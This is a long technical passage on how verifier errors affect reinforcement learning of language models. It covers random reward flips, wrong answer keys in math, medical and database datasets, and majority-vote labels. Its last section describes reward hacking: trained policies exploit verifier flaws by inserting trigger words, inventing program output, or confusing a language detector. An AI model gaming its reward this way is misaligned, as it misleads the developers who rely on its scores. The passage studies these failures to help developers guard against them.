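With a perfect verifier the difference is 1, so random errors multiply it by J, here 0.8.

GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward. In a large group the mean is $q = (1 - Sp) + Jc$, or 0.26 in this example. This leaves a correct response with $J(1-c)$, or 0.64, and an incorrect one with $-Jc$, or −0.16. A perfect verifier would give 0.8 and −0.2, so the verifier's errors multiply both values by J. The false positive rate has no other effect at this step, because it adds the same amount to every response's expected reward and subtracting the mean removes that amount.

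Finally, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The gap between the average advantages of correct and incorrect responses becomes J/σ, which is 0.8 ÷ 0.44 = 1.8 here, compared with 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 for a perfect verifier. The gap is therefore 73% of its error-free size, rather than the 80% that J alone would give, because the errors also make the rewards more variable.

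### Rate, not fate

Rad and colleagues use this gap to predict the course of training. Let $b = 1 - c$ be the share of bad answers to a question. They treat the policy as a choice between a good and a bad answer, controlled by the log-odds of a bad one. An average update lowers the log-odds in proportion to $b(1-b)$ times the gap J/σ. A small change in the log-odds in turn changes $b$ by $b(1-b)$ times as much. Together these give

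$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(b)}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

where $t$ is training time and $\eta$ is the learning rate. This is a mean-field equation, which means that it replaces the luck of sampling with averages. It is accurate for large groups and small updates.

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the share of bad answers falls toward zero if J is positive, has no tendency to move if J is zero, and rises until every answer is bad if J is negative. The policy has to give both good and bad answers at the start, because training can't reinforce a good answer that the policy never produces.

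For any positive J, the equation therefore has the same end point as it does for a perfect verifier. Random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, which Rad and colleagues summarize as "rate, not fate." They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the computation needed.

Verifier errors slow training more as accuracy rises. According to the equation, training with a verifier whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 takes 1.3 times as long as with a perfect verifier to go from 20% to 50% correct, 1.5 times as long to go from 50% to 95%, and 2.9 times as long to go from 95% to 99%. Late in training, nearly all the responses are correct, so a perfect verifier gives nearly all of them the same reward. The standard deviation of the rewards is then tiny, and dividing by it magnifies the few differences that remain. False negatives keep the standard deviation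 up, so the noisy run loses this magnification. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore see a lower final accuracy even if the theory is right.

### What a penalty for leaving the starting model changes

Many developers penalize the policy more the further it moves from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models give to the same responses. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that with this penalty at a fixed β, random errors make training settle at a strictly lower accuracy than it would with a perfect verifier.

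The result is easiest to see in the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which they used for most of their experiments. The policy that best trades reward against the penalty multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the response's expected reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Expected rewards for correct and incorrect responses differ by J, so the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of $e^{J/\beta}$:

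$$\frac{c_{\text{final}}}{1-c_{\text{final}}} = \frac{c_{\text{start}}}{1-c_{\text{start}}}\;e^{J/\beta}$$

For a question that the starting model gets right 20% of the time, the final accuracy is:

| J | No penalty | β = 0.1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | over 99.9% | 93% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 99.9% | 86% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 65% | 36% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The two results differ because "Rate, not fate" assumes that there is no penalty. Without one, nothing opposes the reward, so even a weak signal eventually moves the policy all the way to the behavior it favors. A penalty pulls the policy back toward its starting point with a strength that doesn't depend on the verifier, so a weaker signal leaves the policy closer to that point. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they add a penalty to their equation.

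How much this matters depends heavily on β. With β at 0.01, a value used in one of the experiments below, the odds would grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, even with a J of 0.2. A penalty that weak would barely reduce accuracy if training continued long enough, so it can't easily explain a large loss.

### Flipping the reward of single responses

To test the theory, researchers randomly flip some of the decisions of a verifier they trust. Rad and colleagues did this on Python programming problems, with hidden tests as the trusted verifier. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on 10,239 problems with eight responses to each and no KL penalty. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 updates each time, and measured what share of 594 other problems the model solved on its first attempt. It solved 12.8% before training.

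| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the equation predicts. The speed fit less well. A J of −0.1 should make the policy worse only slowly, but accuracy fell almost to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer responses, which the software cut off and gave a reward of 0, adding false negatives. The experiment also can't confirm that noisy runs reach the same end point as the clean run, because none had caught up when training stopped. The researchers say they are agnostic about what would have happened later.

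El Mansouri and colleagues found that the same J can lower scores by very different amounts in different models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% with clean rewards, 69.4% at a J of 0.7 and 48.4% at a J of 0.1. On harder competition problems, a J of 0.3 lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 27 points, from 52.2% to 24.9%, but lowered the score of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B by only 0.2 points.

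The theory with a penalty predicts that models settle at a lower accuracy, but these runs don't show that they had. Gupta and Joshi point out that training had a fixed length and lacked clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change a response's probability. In a short test, restoring clipping raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points.

If noise only slows learning, more computation should make up for it. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* by training Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. They varied each error rate from 0 to 0.5 and sampled 8, 16 or 32 responses per question, with one run per setting and a β of 0.01. Sampling more responses helped at every noise level, but noisy runs still generally did worse than clean runs with the same number of responses.

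They conclude that more computation can't replace a better verifier, but the experiment doesn't really test "rate, not fate". The mean-field equation already assumes an unlimited number of responses to each question, so sampling more of them reduces sampling noise without moving training further along. That would take more updates, and every run made only one pass through the data. Extra responses could also offset a good deal of reward noise. In an additional set of runs, the larger model did better with 30% of its rewards flipped and 64 responses per question than with clean rewards and four responses.

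Some evidence, however, suggests that noise does more than slow training. Mitsuhashi and colleagues stopped after one pass because, in preliminary runs, the training reward had leveled off well before the end at every noise level. If noise had only slowed the runs, they should still have been improving. According to the formula above, the penalty was too weak to hold them back. The most likely explanation is that a real model uses the same parameters for every question and has to apply what it learns to new ones, whereas both theories treat each question separately.

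### Which kind of error costs more?

At a J of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model did better when the errors were false negatives (16.0%) than false positives (14.6%). Mitsuhashi and colleagues report the opposite and advise developers to reduce false negatives first. But the equations they fitted to their results support this only for the larger model. Compared with a false positive rate of 0.5, a false negative rate of 0.5 gives an accuracy about 2 points lower for the larger model but about 4 points higher for the smaller one.

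The gap J/σ may explain this difference. For a given J, false positives make rewards more variable than false negatives do when the policy gets fewer than half of its answers right, and less variable when it gets more than half right. False positives should therefore slow learning more on hard questions, and false negatives more on easy ones. If the policy started at 12.8% correct on every Python problem, the gap would be 1.56 with the false negatives and 0.68 with the false positives. In groups of only eight responses, the two values are much closer, about 0.75 and 0.60, which fits the modest difference in the results.

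The other results also fit. With clean rewards, the fitted accuracy was 40% to 53% for the smaller Qwen model and 61% to 68% for the larger one, so false negatives did more harm than false positives only for the model that was usually right. With one run per setting, this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that neither type of error is always worse.

### Flipping every reward for a question

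The highest reported tolerance for noise comes from experiments that flip all the rewards for a question together. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 math problems with four responses to each. They used PPO, an older algorithm that compares rewards with a learned estimate instead of the group's mean, and no KL penalty. They flipped all the rewards for a random share of the questions, so that correct responses earned 0 and incorrect ones earned 1. With 40% of questions flipped, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% with clean rewards. With 50% flipped, J is zero and the model failed to learn.

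Much of this improvement may have depended little on correct rewards. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for phrases such as "First I need to" without checking its answers. Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the responses grew too long to finish. The correctness signal left after 40% of rewards were flipped therefore added at most about two points over rewarding these phrases. Lv and colleagues infer that the model had already learned to solve such problems before reinforcement learning, which mainly brought this ability out.

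That would also explain why tolerance depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, although J was still 0.4. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) attributes such differences to the text models are trained on before reinforcement learning. After additional training on mathematical text, a Llama model responded to reinforcement learning much as Qwen models do.

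Old benchmarks make the Qwen results even harder to interpret. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. The mean-field equation predicts no improvement from random rewards. One disputed explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

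Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested flips on programming, where running the code gives a reliable check. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems and scored it by the share of tests its programs passed on 90 others. With clean rewards, training raised the score from 0.487 to 0.890. To add errors, they reversed every test result for every response to a problem, with a fixed probability each time the problem came up. At probabilities up to 20%, the average score stayed within 1 point of the clean result. It was 2 points lower at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%. The title is stronger than these results support, because the 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

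The researchers also left one part of the reward uncorrupted, a penalty for responses without a code block, so some of the improvement may have come from learning the format. In a smaller check on graduate-level science questions, with one run per setting, the best scores were 0.600 with clean rewards and 0.603 with a 30% chance of reversal.

Reversing a whole group only changes the sign of every advantage, so it does less damage than independent flips, which also change how the responses rank within the group and make the rewards more variable. If each group is reversed with probability $p$, the average advantage is the clean one multiplied by $1-2p$, which is exactly J. In the example at the start of this section, independent flips left 73% of the signal, while reversing a tenth of the groups would leave 80%.

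Lv and colleagues had assumed the reverse, that flipping single responses would barely affect the final result. The results slightly support the calculation. When Plesner and colleagues applied 10% noise, the best score averaged 0.891 with whole groups flipped and 0.864 with single responses flipped, compared with 0.900 for clean rewards. The single-response figure comes from only two runs.

### What "random" would require in medicine or law

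In all these experiments, the errors came from a random number generator. A medical or legal verifier would behave the same way only if its rates of rejecting correct responses and accepting incorrect ones were each the same on every question. Its errors would also have to be independent each time a question came up.

The first condition fails when some cases are harder than others, as with the French legal passages, or when a mistake affects only some patients, as with the misspelled variable name in MedCalc-Bench. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% of those to the easiest.

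Average error rates can hide such differences. Suppose a verifier is perfect on nine questions out of ten and exactly backward on the tenth. Its average J is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, the same as that of the verifier with random errors at the start of this section. But the mean-field equation applies to each question separately. Without a penalty, a policy trained with the random errors would still reach 100% on every question, while one trained with the other verifier would reach 100% on nine and fall to zero on the tenth.

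The second condition fails whenever the error is in the reference answer. A clerk may tick the wrong box on a court form at random, but the mistake stays in the dataset, and the policy is trained on it every time the question returns. By contrast, in the 150 updates that Lv and colleagues show, the model saw fewer than 20,000 of the 57,000 problems, so it had little chance to learn from the same flipped question twice. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors at each encounter and say that their experiments don't represent a verifier's persistent blind spots.

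A developer could make some errors less persistent by sending each response to a randomly chosen physician, so that the policy couldn't adapt to one physician's habits. The error rate would still depend on the question, though, because physicians would disagree more about some cases than others.

Error rates can also change as the policy learns. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained a model with a weak medical judge and tracked the grading criteria for which the model newly received credit. The undeserved share of this credit grew from 39% to 65% during training. If the judge's error rates had stayed constant while the policy improved, that share should have fallen. There was no such trend with a stronger judge.

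## When the reference answer is wrong and the model learns it

Suppose the answer key for the kidney question contained 21.5, the result of applying the coefficient for women to a male patient. The policy writes eight responses. Two reach the correct 25.2, three reach 21.5, and three make other mistakes. The verifier rejects both correct responses, so its sensitivity on this question is 0. It accepts three of the six incorrect ones, so its specificity is 0.5 and its J is −0.5. In general, if the policy gives the correct answer with probability $c$ and the key's wrong answer with probability $w$,

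$$J_{\text{question}} = -\frac{w}{1-c}$$

This can be zero or negative but never positive, however high the verifier's average J over the whole dataset.

The question's J also falls during training, approaching −1 as the policy moves toward 21.5 and more of its incorrect responses match the key.

### Wrong answers the model can reach

If no response matches the wrong answer, all eight get a reward of 0 and the question only wastes computation. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call such a label inactive, and call a wrong label active if the policy can produce it. A language model gives almost any answer some probability, so the difference is one of degree. An answer with a probability of 20% appears at least once in 83% of groups of eight, while one with a probability of 0.1% appears in 0.8%.

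A typing error such as 31.0 in the kidney question's key has little effect on training. The policy is unlikely to reach 31.0, and any faulty reasoning that did would probably earn nothing on the next patient. A misapplied scoring rule is more dangerous. Ye and colleagues found that the MedCalc-Bench script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which adds up points for a patient's eye, verbal and motor responses, counted one value twice. The inflated score is still a small whole number, so a policy can easily produce it by chance. Counting the value twice then earns a reward on every question with the same error, so the policy can learn to do it.

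Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by training Qwen3-4B on 800 math problems. For inactive labels, they replaced correct answers with text the model was very unlikely to write. For active labels, they used wrong answers the model gave during training. The table shows average scores on six math benchmarks, on which the model averaged 24.8 before training.

| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
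|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Active labels did more damage than inactive ones at every level, and at 90% they left the model worse than it started. With 90% inactive labels, the model still gained 11 points from 80 correctly labeled problems. But between 30% and 70%, the results for the two types differ by less than two points.

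Inactive labels also seem to do more harm than just reducing the number of useful training questions. The model scored 44.5 with 720 correct labels out of 800, but only 40.5 in a larger run with 2,000 correct labels out of 4,000. Chance differences between runs may explain some of this gap.

Wrong labels don't take over immediately. When half the labels were wrong, the model's most common answers at first became more accurate on mislabeled questions as well as on correctly labeled ones. Only later did the mislabeled questions fall behind. Yang and colleagues attribute this to shared parameters, since learning to solve one problem also helps with others. In their analysis, if the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong label, it keeps gaining on it as long as

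$$\gamma\,(1-\rho)\,G_c > \rho\,G_n$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of wrong labels, $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labeled and mislabeled questions, and $\gamma$ measures how much learning on correctly labeled questions carries over to mislabeled ones. If $G_c = G_n$ and $\gamma$ is 0.25, wrong labels prevail once they exceed 20% of the data.

What a model learns from one mislabeled question can also carry over to others. If the reference answers all follow the same faulty rule, their updates push the policy in the same direction.

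### Most rewards can be right when most labels are wrong

Some developers train without an answer key. They use the policy's most common answer to each question as the reference answer and reward the responses that match it. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *TTRL* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a set of American competition problems. At first, only 37% of the reference answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were.

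The rewards were more accurate than the labels because the model's wrong answers were scattered. Its most common answer made up only 16.6% of its responses, so most wrong responses differed from the wrong label and correctly earned no reward. On a mislabeled question, a reward is wrong only when the response matches the wrong label or is correct, and the reported figures imply that this happened for about 13% of responses to such questions. The proportion varies with the setting. *TR-ICRL* (2026), which uses majority votes as feedback in a model's prompt, reports that 71.7% of rewards and 16.6% of labels were right on the same competition.

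The 92% is less reassuring than it sounds. If one of eight responses matches a wrong label and the other seven give different wrong answers, seven of the eight rewards are right, but the update reinforces only the wrong answer that matches the label.

Training nevertheless raised the model's accuracy on these problems from 12.9% to 40.2%, probably because wrong labels matched few responses and so provided a weaker signal than correct ones. Zuo and colleagues add that the labels improve as the policy improves.

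The same process can also make a wrong majority permanent. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual questions while three models trained on majority labels. Across two math benchmarks, the models lost accuracy on 21.6% of questions and learned to solve 0.7%. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, lost accuracy on 53.8% of the MATH-500 questions, although its average score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. On the questions where it lost accuracy or never succeeded, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time at the start of training and almost never in the last third. Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of the MATH-500 questions, lost accuracy on only 0.8% of them.

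*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the wrong labels cause the damage. A model trained on majority labels improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly, but performance stayed stable when the researchers excluded the wrong labels. Unlike majority labels, a fixed answer key can't change as the policy changes, but in both cases a rising average can hide losses on individual questions.

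### Training on a model's own mistakes

An earlier study reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained entirely on wrong labels, came within 5% of the MATH-500 accuracy it reached with correct ones. The labels were answers that the same model had produced and a checker had marked wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of these labels and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the original checker hadn't recognized a correct answer in a different format.

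Zhu and Kang then asked GPT-5 Pro to list every correct answer to each problem. They removed any "wrong" label that a symbolic checker or GPT-5 matched to the list. This eliminated 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems. GPT-5 Pro can make mistakes, so some of the removed labels may in fact have been wrong, but discarding them only makes the dataset smaller. A manual check of 100 of the GPT-5 judge's decisions found no errors.

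Training on the cleaned set of wrong labels did more harm than the earlier study suggested. Average accuracy was 1.5 points lower with 10% wrong labels than with all correct labels, and 9.8 points lower with 100% wrong labels. The drop at 10% could be chance, but the steady decline as the share of wrong labels increased probably isn't.

With one attempt at each problem, the model trained on only wrong labels still did better than it had before training. The question-level J would predict a collapse, at least on the training questions. But a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format did as well or better, so the improvement probably didn't come from the labels. With several attempts at each problem, the model trained on wrong labels solved up to 6.1 percentage points fewer problems than the starting model.

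The wrong labels were easy for the model to reproduce because they were its own mistakes. Its average training reward was 149% higher with these labels than with correct ones. A developer watching only the training reward would have preferred the run that was learning the wrong answers.

When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as labels, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model. This is surprising, because such labels should rarely match a response and so should do little harm. GRPO may have caused the drop by greatly amplifying rare successes. In the groups of 16 used here, a single accepted response gets an advantage of about +3.9, even if it matched by accident. Yang and colleagues' inactive labels were text that the model would practically never write, so they caused fewer accidental matches. An arbitrary wrong label is therefore safe only if the model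 almost never produces it.

Models differ in how well they tolerate wrong labels. In the experiments in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, the wrong labels were each model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in math and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama models deteriorated at 50%. Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with wrong labels as with correct ones, which suggests that it was memorizing the wrong labels.

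As with random rewards, Qwen's apparent robustness may partly reflect earlier exposure to the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), rewarding incorrect majority answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score but not Llama's. Zhu and Kang reduced this problem by including two competitions held after the model's release. When all labels were wrong, the loss was 10.0 points on the AIME and 8.5 on the AMC. Each figure combines an older and a newer year of the competition.

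Gupta and Joshi argue that these results don't contradict the studies that found tolerance for random reward flips, because the errors are of different kinds.

### Mistakes made by human annotators

Zhu and Kang also studied accidental errors in BIRD, a collection of questions about databases, each paired with a query that a human annotator wrote to retrieve the answer. The verifier runs the model's query and the reference query and compares the results. One researcher proposed corrections to a random sample of 600 training examples, and another checked the corrections. They corrected 372 examples, or 62%.

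They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected examples. The models trained on the originals scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower, and correcting for known error rates did not reliably recover the lost points.

This is stronger evidence about real datasets than the math experiments are, because the mistakes are natural and the result holds for several large models. An outside company, Arcwise, also supplied corrections for the test questions, so the models weren't graded on Zhu and Kang's own labels. But two members of the team had approved those corrections, and if they shared Arcwise's views on ambiguous questions, the grading would slightly favor the models trained on the team's corrected set. The training set was also small, and the models went through it ten times, so they had many chances to learn each mistake. A larger dataset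 seen once or twice might do less damage.

### Two copies of a medical model

Ye and colleagues ran a similar experiment in medicine. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 4,593 MedCalc-Bench questions, in the same order and with the same settings. They rewarded one copy for matching the original reference answers and the other for matching the new answers from their audit. Both started at 28% accuracy on the 50 questions that physicians had answered. Late in training, the copy trained on the new answers averaged 51.9%, and the copy trained on the original answers averaged 38.4%.

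The copy trained on the original labels still improved by about 10 points. It also did better than one might expect, given that the original answers to these 50 questions matched the physicians' only 20% of the time. It had apparently learned enough from the correct labels to avoid some of the benchmark's mistakes.

Ye and colleagues chose the 50 questions because the two sets of answers disagreed on them, so the 13.5-point gap doesn't describe medical calculation in general. The gap also amounts to only about seven questions. The reported 95% interval, 10.6 to 16.6 points, reflects how scores varied between checkpoints late in the two runs. It would be much wider if it also allowed for a different choice of questions.

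On the larger test set of 887 questions, the copy trained on the new labels scored 71.4% and the other 62.6%, a gap of 8.7 points before rounding. The same copy scored higher in all nine combinations of learning rate and KL penalty that the researchers tried, so the result probably didn't depend on one setting. But the researchers graded both copies against new answers from the same process that had produced the new training labels. If that process consistently misapplied a rule, the copy trained on its answers would get credit for repeating the mistake.

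A rough calculation suggests this could matter. The original and new answers conflict on 286 of the 887 questions. If the choice of training labels changed scores only on those questions, and by the same 13.5 points as on the physicians' 50, the overall gap would be about 4.4 points, half the gap Ye and colleagues measured. Shared mistakes could account for some of the rest. Training on the original labels may also have made the model worse on undisputed questions, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

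Some of the gap may also come from learning when not to answer. The new answer was "unknown" for 66 of the 887 questions, while the original labels never rewarded the model for abstaining. If one copy had abstained correctly on all 66 and the other on none, that alone would account for a gap of 7.4 points. Learning to abstain would be a real improvement, but it's different from avoiding a faulty scoring rule.

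The advantage nearly disappeared on other tests. The copy trained on the new labels was ahead by 0.2 to 1.0 points on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, and by 0.2 to 1.9 points on two revised versions of MedCalc-Bench. These revisions may understate its advantage, because they come from the benchmark's original builders and the later one still contains some of the errors that Krohn-Grimberghe found. Grading against those errors would favor the copy trained on the original key.

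Ye and colleagues tested only one base model. A larger one might rely more on its existing medical knowledge and be less likely to learn a faulty rule, or it might learn the rule faster from the rewards. The database experiments suggest that size alone doesn't protect a model, since even models with hundreds of billions of parameters did worse with the uncorrected labels.

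## Errors the model can learn to exploit

A wrong reference answer stays the same throughout training, but a verifier's error rates may change even if the verifier itself does not. Sensitivity and specificity are averages over the responses the verifier grades, and training changes those responses. An audit of the starting model's responses can therefore be badly out of date after a few hundred updates.

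### Different patients, different accuracy

A similar problem in medicine is the spectrum effect, in which a test's sensitivity and specificity vary between groups of patients. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that most diseases come in degrees. A small measurement error can push a borderline patient across the diagnostic threshold, but it rarely matters for a patient far from that threshold. Tests are therefore wrong more often in groups with many borderline patients. A pregnancy test would appear more accurate in an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are very early in pregnancy.

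The spectrum effect is separate from the effect of prevalence on predictive value, and Usher-Smith and colleagues give an example in which both occur. A family doctor reads a study of a test for bacterial infection that reports a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. The study compared 40 infected hospital patients with 60 patients from an orthopedic clinic, and about 96% of the positive results were correct. Only 10% of the family doctor's own patients with similar symptoms have a bacterial infection. If the test were equally accurate for them, the lower prevalence alone would reduce the share of positive results that are correct to 78%. But a second study, in the general population, finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. At that accuracy, only 50% of the doctor's positive results would be correct, and the further drop from 78% is due to the spectrum effect.

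The example is invented, but the effect is common. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, studied cervical smear tests in 1,781 women and found that sensitivity or specificity depended on age, study setting and whether the woman had human papillomavirus.

The borderline cases for a verifier are incorrect responses that look right. Zhou and colleagues found that specificity, the share of incorrect solutions a verifier rejects, can drop steeply when stronger models write the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rejected 68% of the incorrect math solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong models' errors are harder to notice because these models tend to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, while weak models often contradict themselves.

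Suppose a policy improves from 30% to 70% correct while the verifier's sensitivity stays at 0.95. If specificity stayed at 0.68, the share of accepted responses that are correct would rise from 56% to 87%, simply because more of the policy's responses are correct. If specificity fell to 0.17, that share would rise to only 73%. Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) would fall from 0.63 to 0.12, leaving very little signal to learn from.

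This calculation assumes that a policy changes as much during training as Llama-3.1-8B differs from Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues didn't test that assumption, and their verifiers had no reference answers. For verifiers that have them, Gupta and Joshi call the drift a hypothesis and advise developers to measure both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training.

### Training selects the verifier's mistakes

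A policy also adapts to its verifier, as patients don't to a test, so training itself can make the verifier's mistakes more common.

Suppose 20% of a policy's responses are correct, 4% are incorrect but contain a trigger that makes the verifier accept them, and the other 76% are incorrect and rejected. The false positive rate is 4 ÷ 80, or 5%, and J is 0.95. The correct responses and the 4% earn the same reward, so in the simplest case training raises both shares by the same factor. Once the rejected responses have disappeared, 83% of responses are correct and 17% contain the trigger. The verifier now accepts every remaining mistake, so its false positive rate is 100% and its J is 0, and learning stops because every response earns the same reward. If the verifier's errors were random instead, training would push the policy toward 100% correct.

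The outcome is worse if the verifier also rejects a tenth of correct responses at random. J starts at 0.85, which still looks good, but a correct response now earns 0.9 on average, while a response that triggers the error earns 1. If no response can do both, the policy that earns the most reward gives only incorrect responses.

Some systematic false positives do not grow in this way. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete software tests accepted some faulty programs. These errors inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but the amount of wrongly accepted code did not grow over 800 updates, and accuracy on new problems hardly changed. The policy apparently never found a general way to produce faulty programs that passed the tests.

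### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues compared types of verifier error on a task where a program can always check the answer. The policy had to add and subtract several decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. It trained on 32,000 such questions, seeing each question once and giving four responses to it. The researchers added one type of error at a time to a perfect verifier.

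They distinguish three harmful outcomes. In a delay, the policy learns more slowly but ends up about as accurate as with a perfect verifier. In a plateau, it stops improving too early. In a collapse, it loses accuracy, often until almost every answer is wrong. The table shows the percentage of 500 new questions answered correctly.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 | |
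| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 | |
| Accepts half of incorrect answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

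OLMo's 80.0 is 13.5 points below its result with a perfect verifier, so "delay" understates the effect. But the main contrast is clear, and it held when the researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model.

When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 updates. The policy could easily get close to the right number and earned no extra reward for getting closer. MedCalc-Bench's 5% margin also accepts approximate answers, although a clinician might not regard a small deviation as an error.

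The two trigger words led to different habits. With "Certainly", the policy began its responses with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. It could still solve the problems. Given 16 attempts at each question, the Qwen model solved 90.0%, compared with 91.0% after error-free training. With "python", the policy wrote code that it couldn't run and invented the output. In one case it answered −33.0534 when the right answer was 79.637. At the start of training, ordinary working earned a reward about one time in five, while a response containing code earned one every time.

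A lower error rate at the start didn't guarantee a better result. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers that the verifier accepted, so that the wrong answers it let through were either all too high or all too low. This verifier made strictly fewer mistakes on any given set of responses, but the policies trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The one-sided error probably taught them to overshoot or undershoot.

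Systematic false negatives did much less damage, because the policy could learn to avoid them. One verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so its false negative rate was close to 100% at first. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. A policy can't always avoid false negatives, though. If a verifier rejects every answer in some field of medicine, the policy can't learn anything about that field from the rewards.

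The "python" error also did less harm when the verifier made it less consistently. When the verifier accepted the word 80% of the time, learning was much slower but accuracy didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the error at all. A correct answer still earned a reward every time, so learning arithmetic was the better strategy.

### What predicts the outcome

To explain why the two words had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

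$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and $A^*_i$ is the advantage that response $i$ would get from a perfect verifier. A positive conditional advantage means that responses with the trigger are better than average. In the kidney question, a correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and an incorrect one has −0.58, so a trigger that appears in three responses, one of them correct, has a conditional advantage of 0.19. If all three are incorrect, it is −0.58.

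The researchers then trained a separate model for each of 51 three-word phrases, with a verifier that accepted any response containing the phrase. They give four examples:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Frequency before training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

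Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread even if they were rare at first, because correct responses often contained them. Accuracy then plateaued. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage spread only if they were common. For example, "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was less common, and the policy learned to solve the problems without it.

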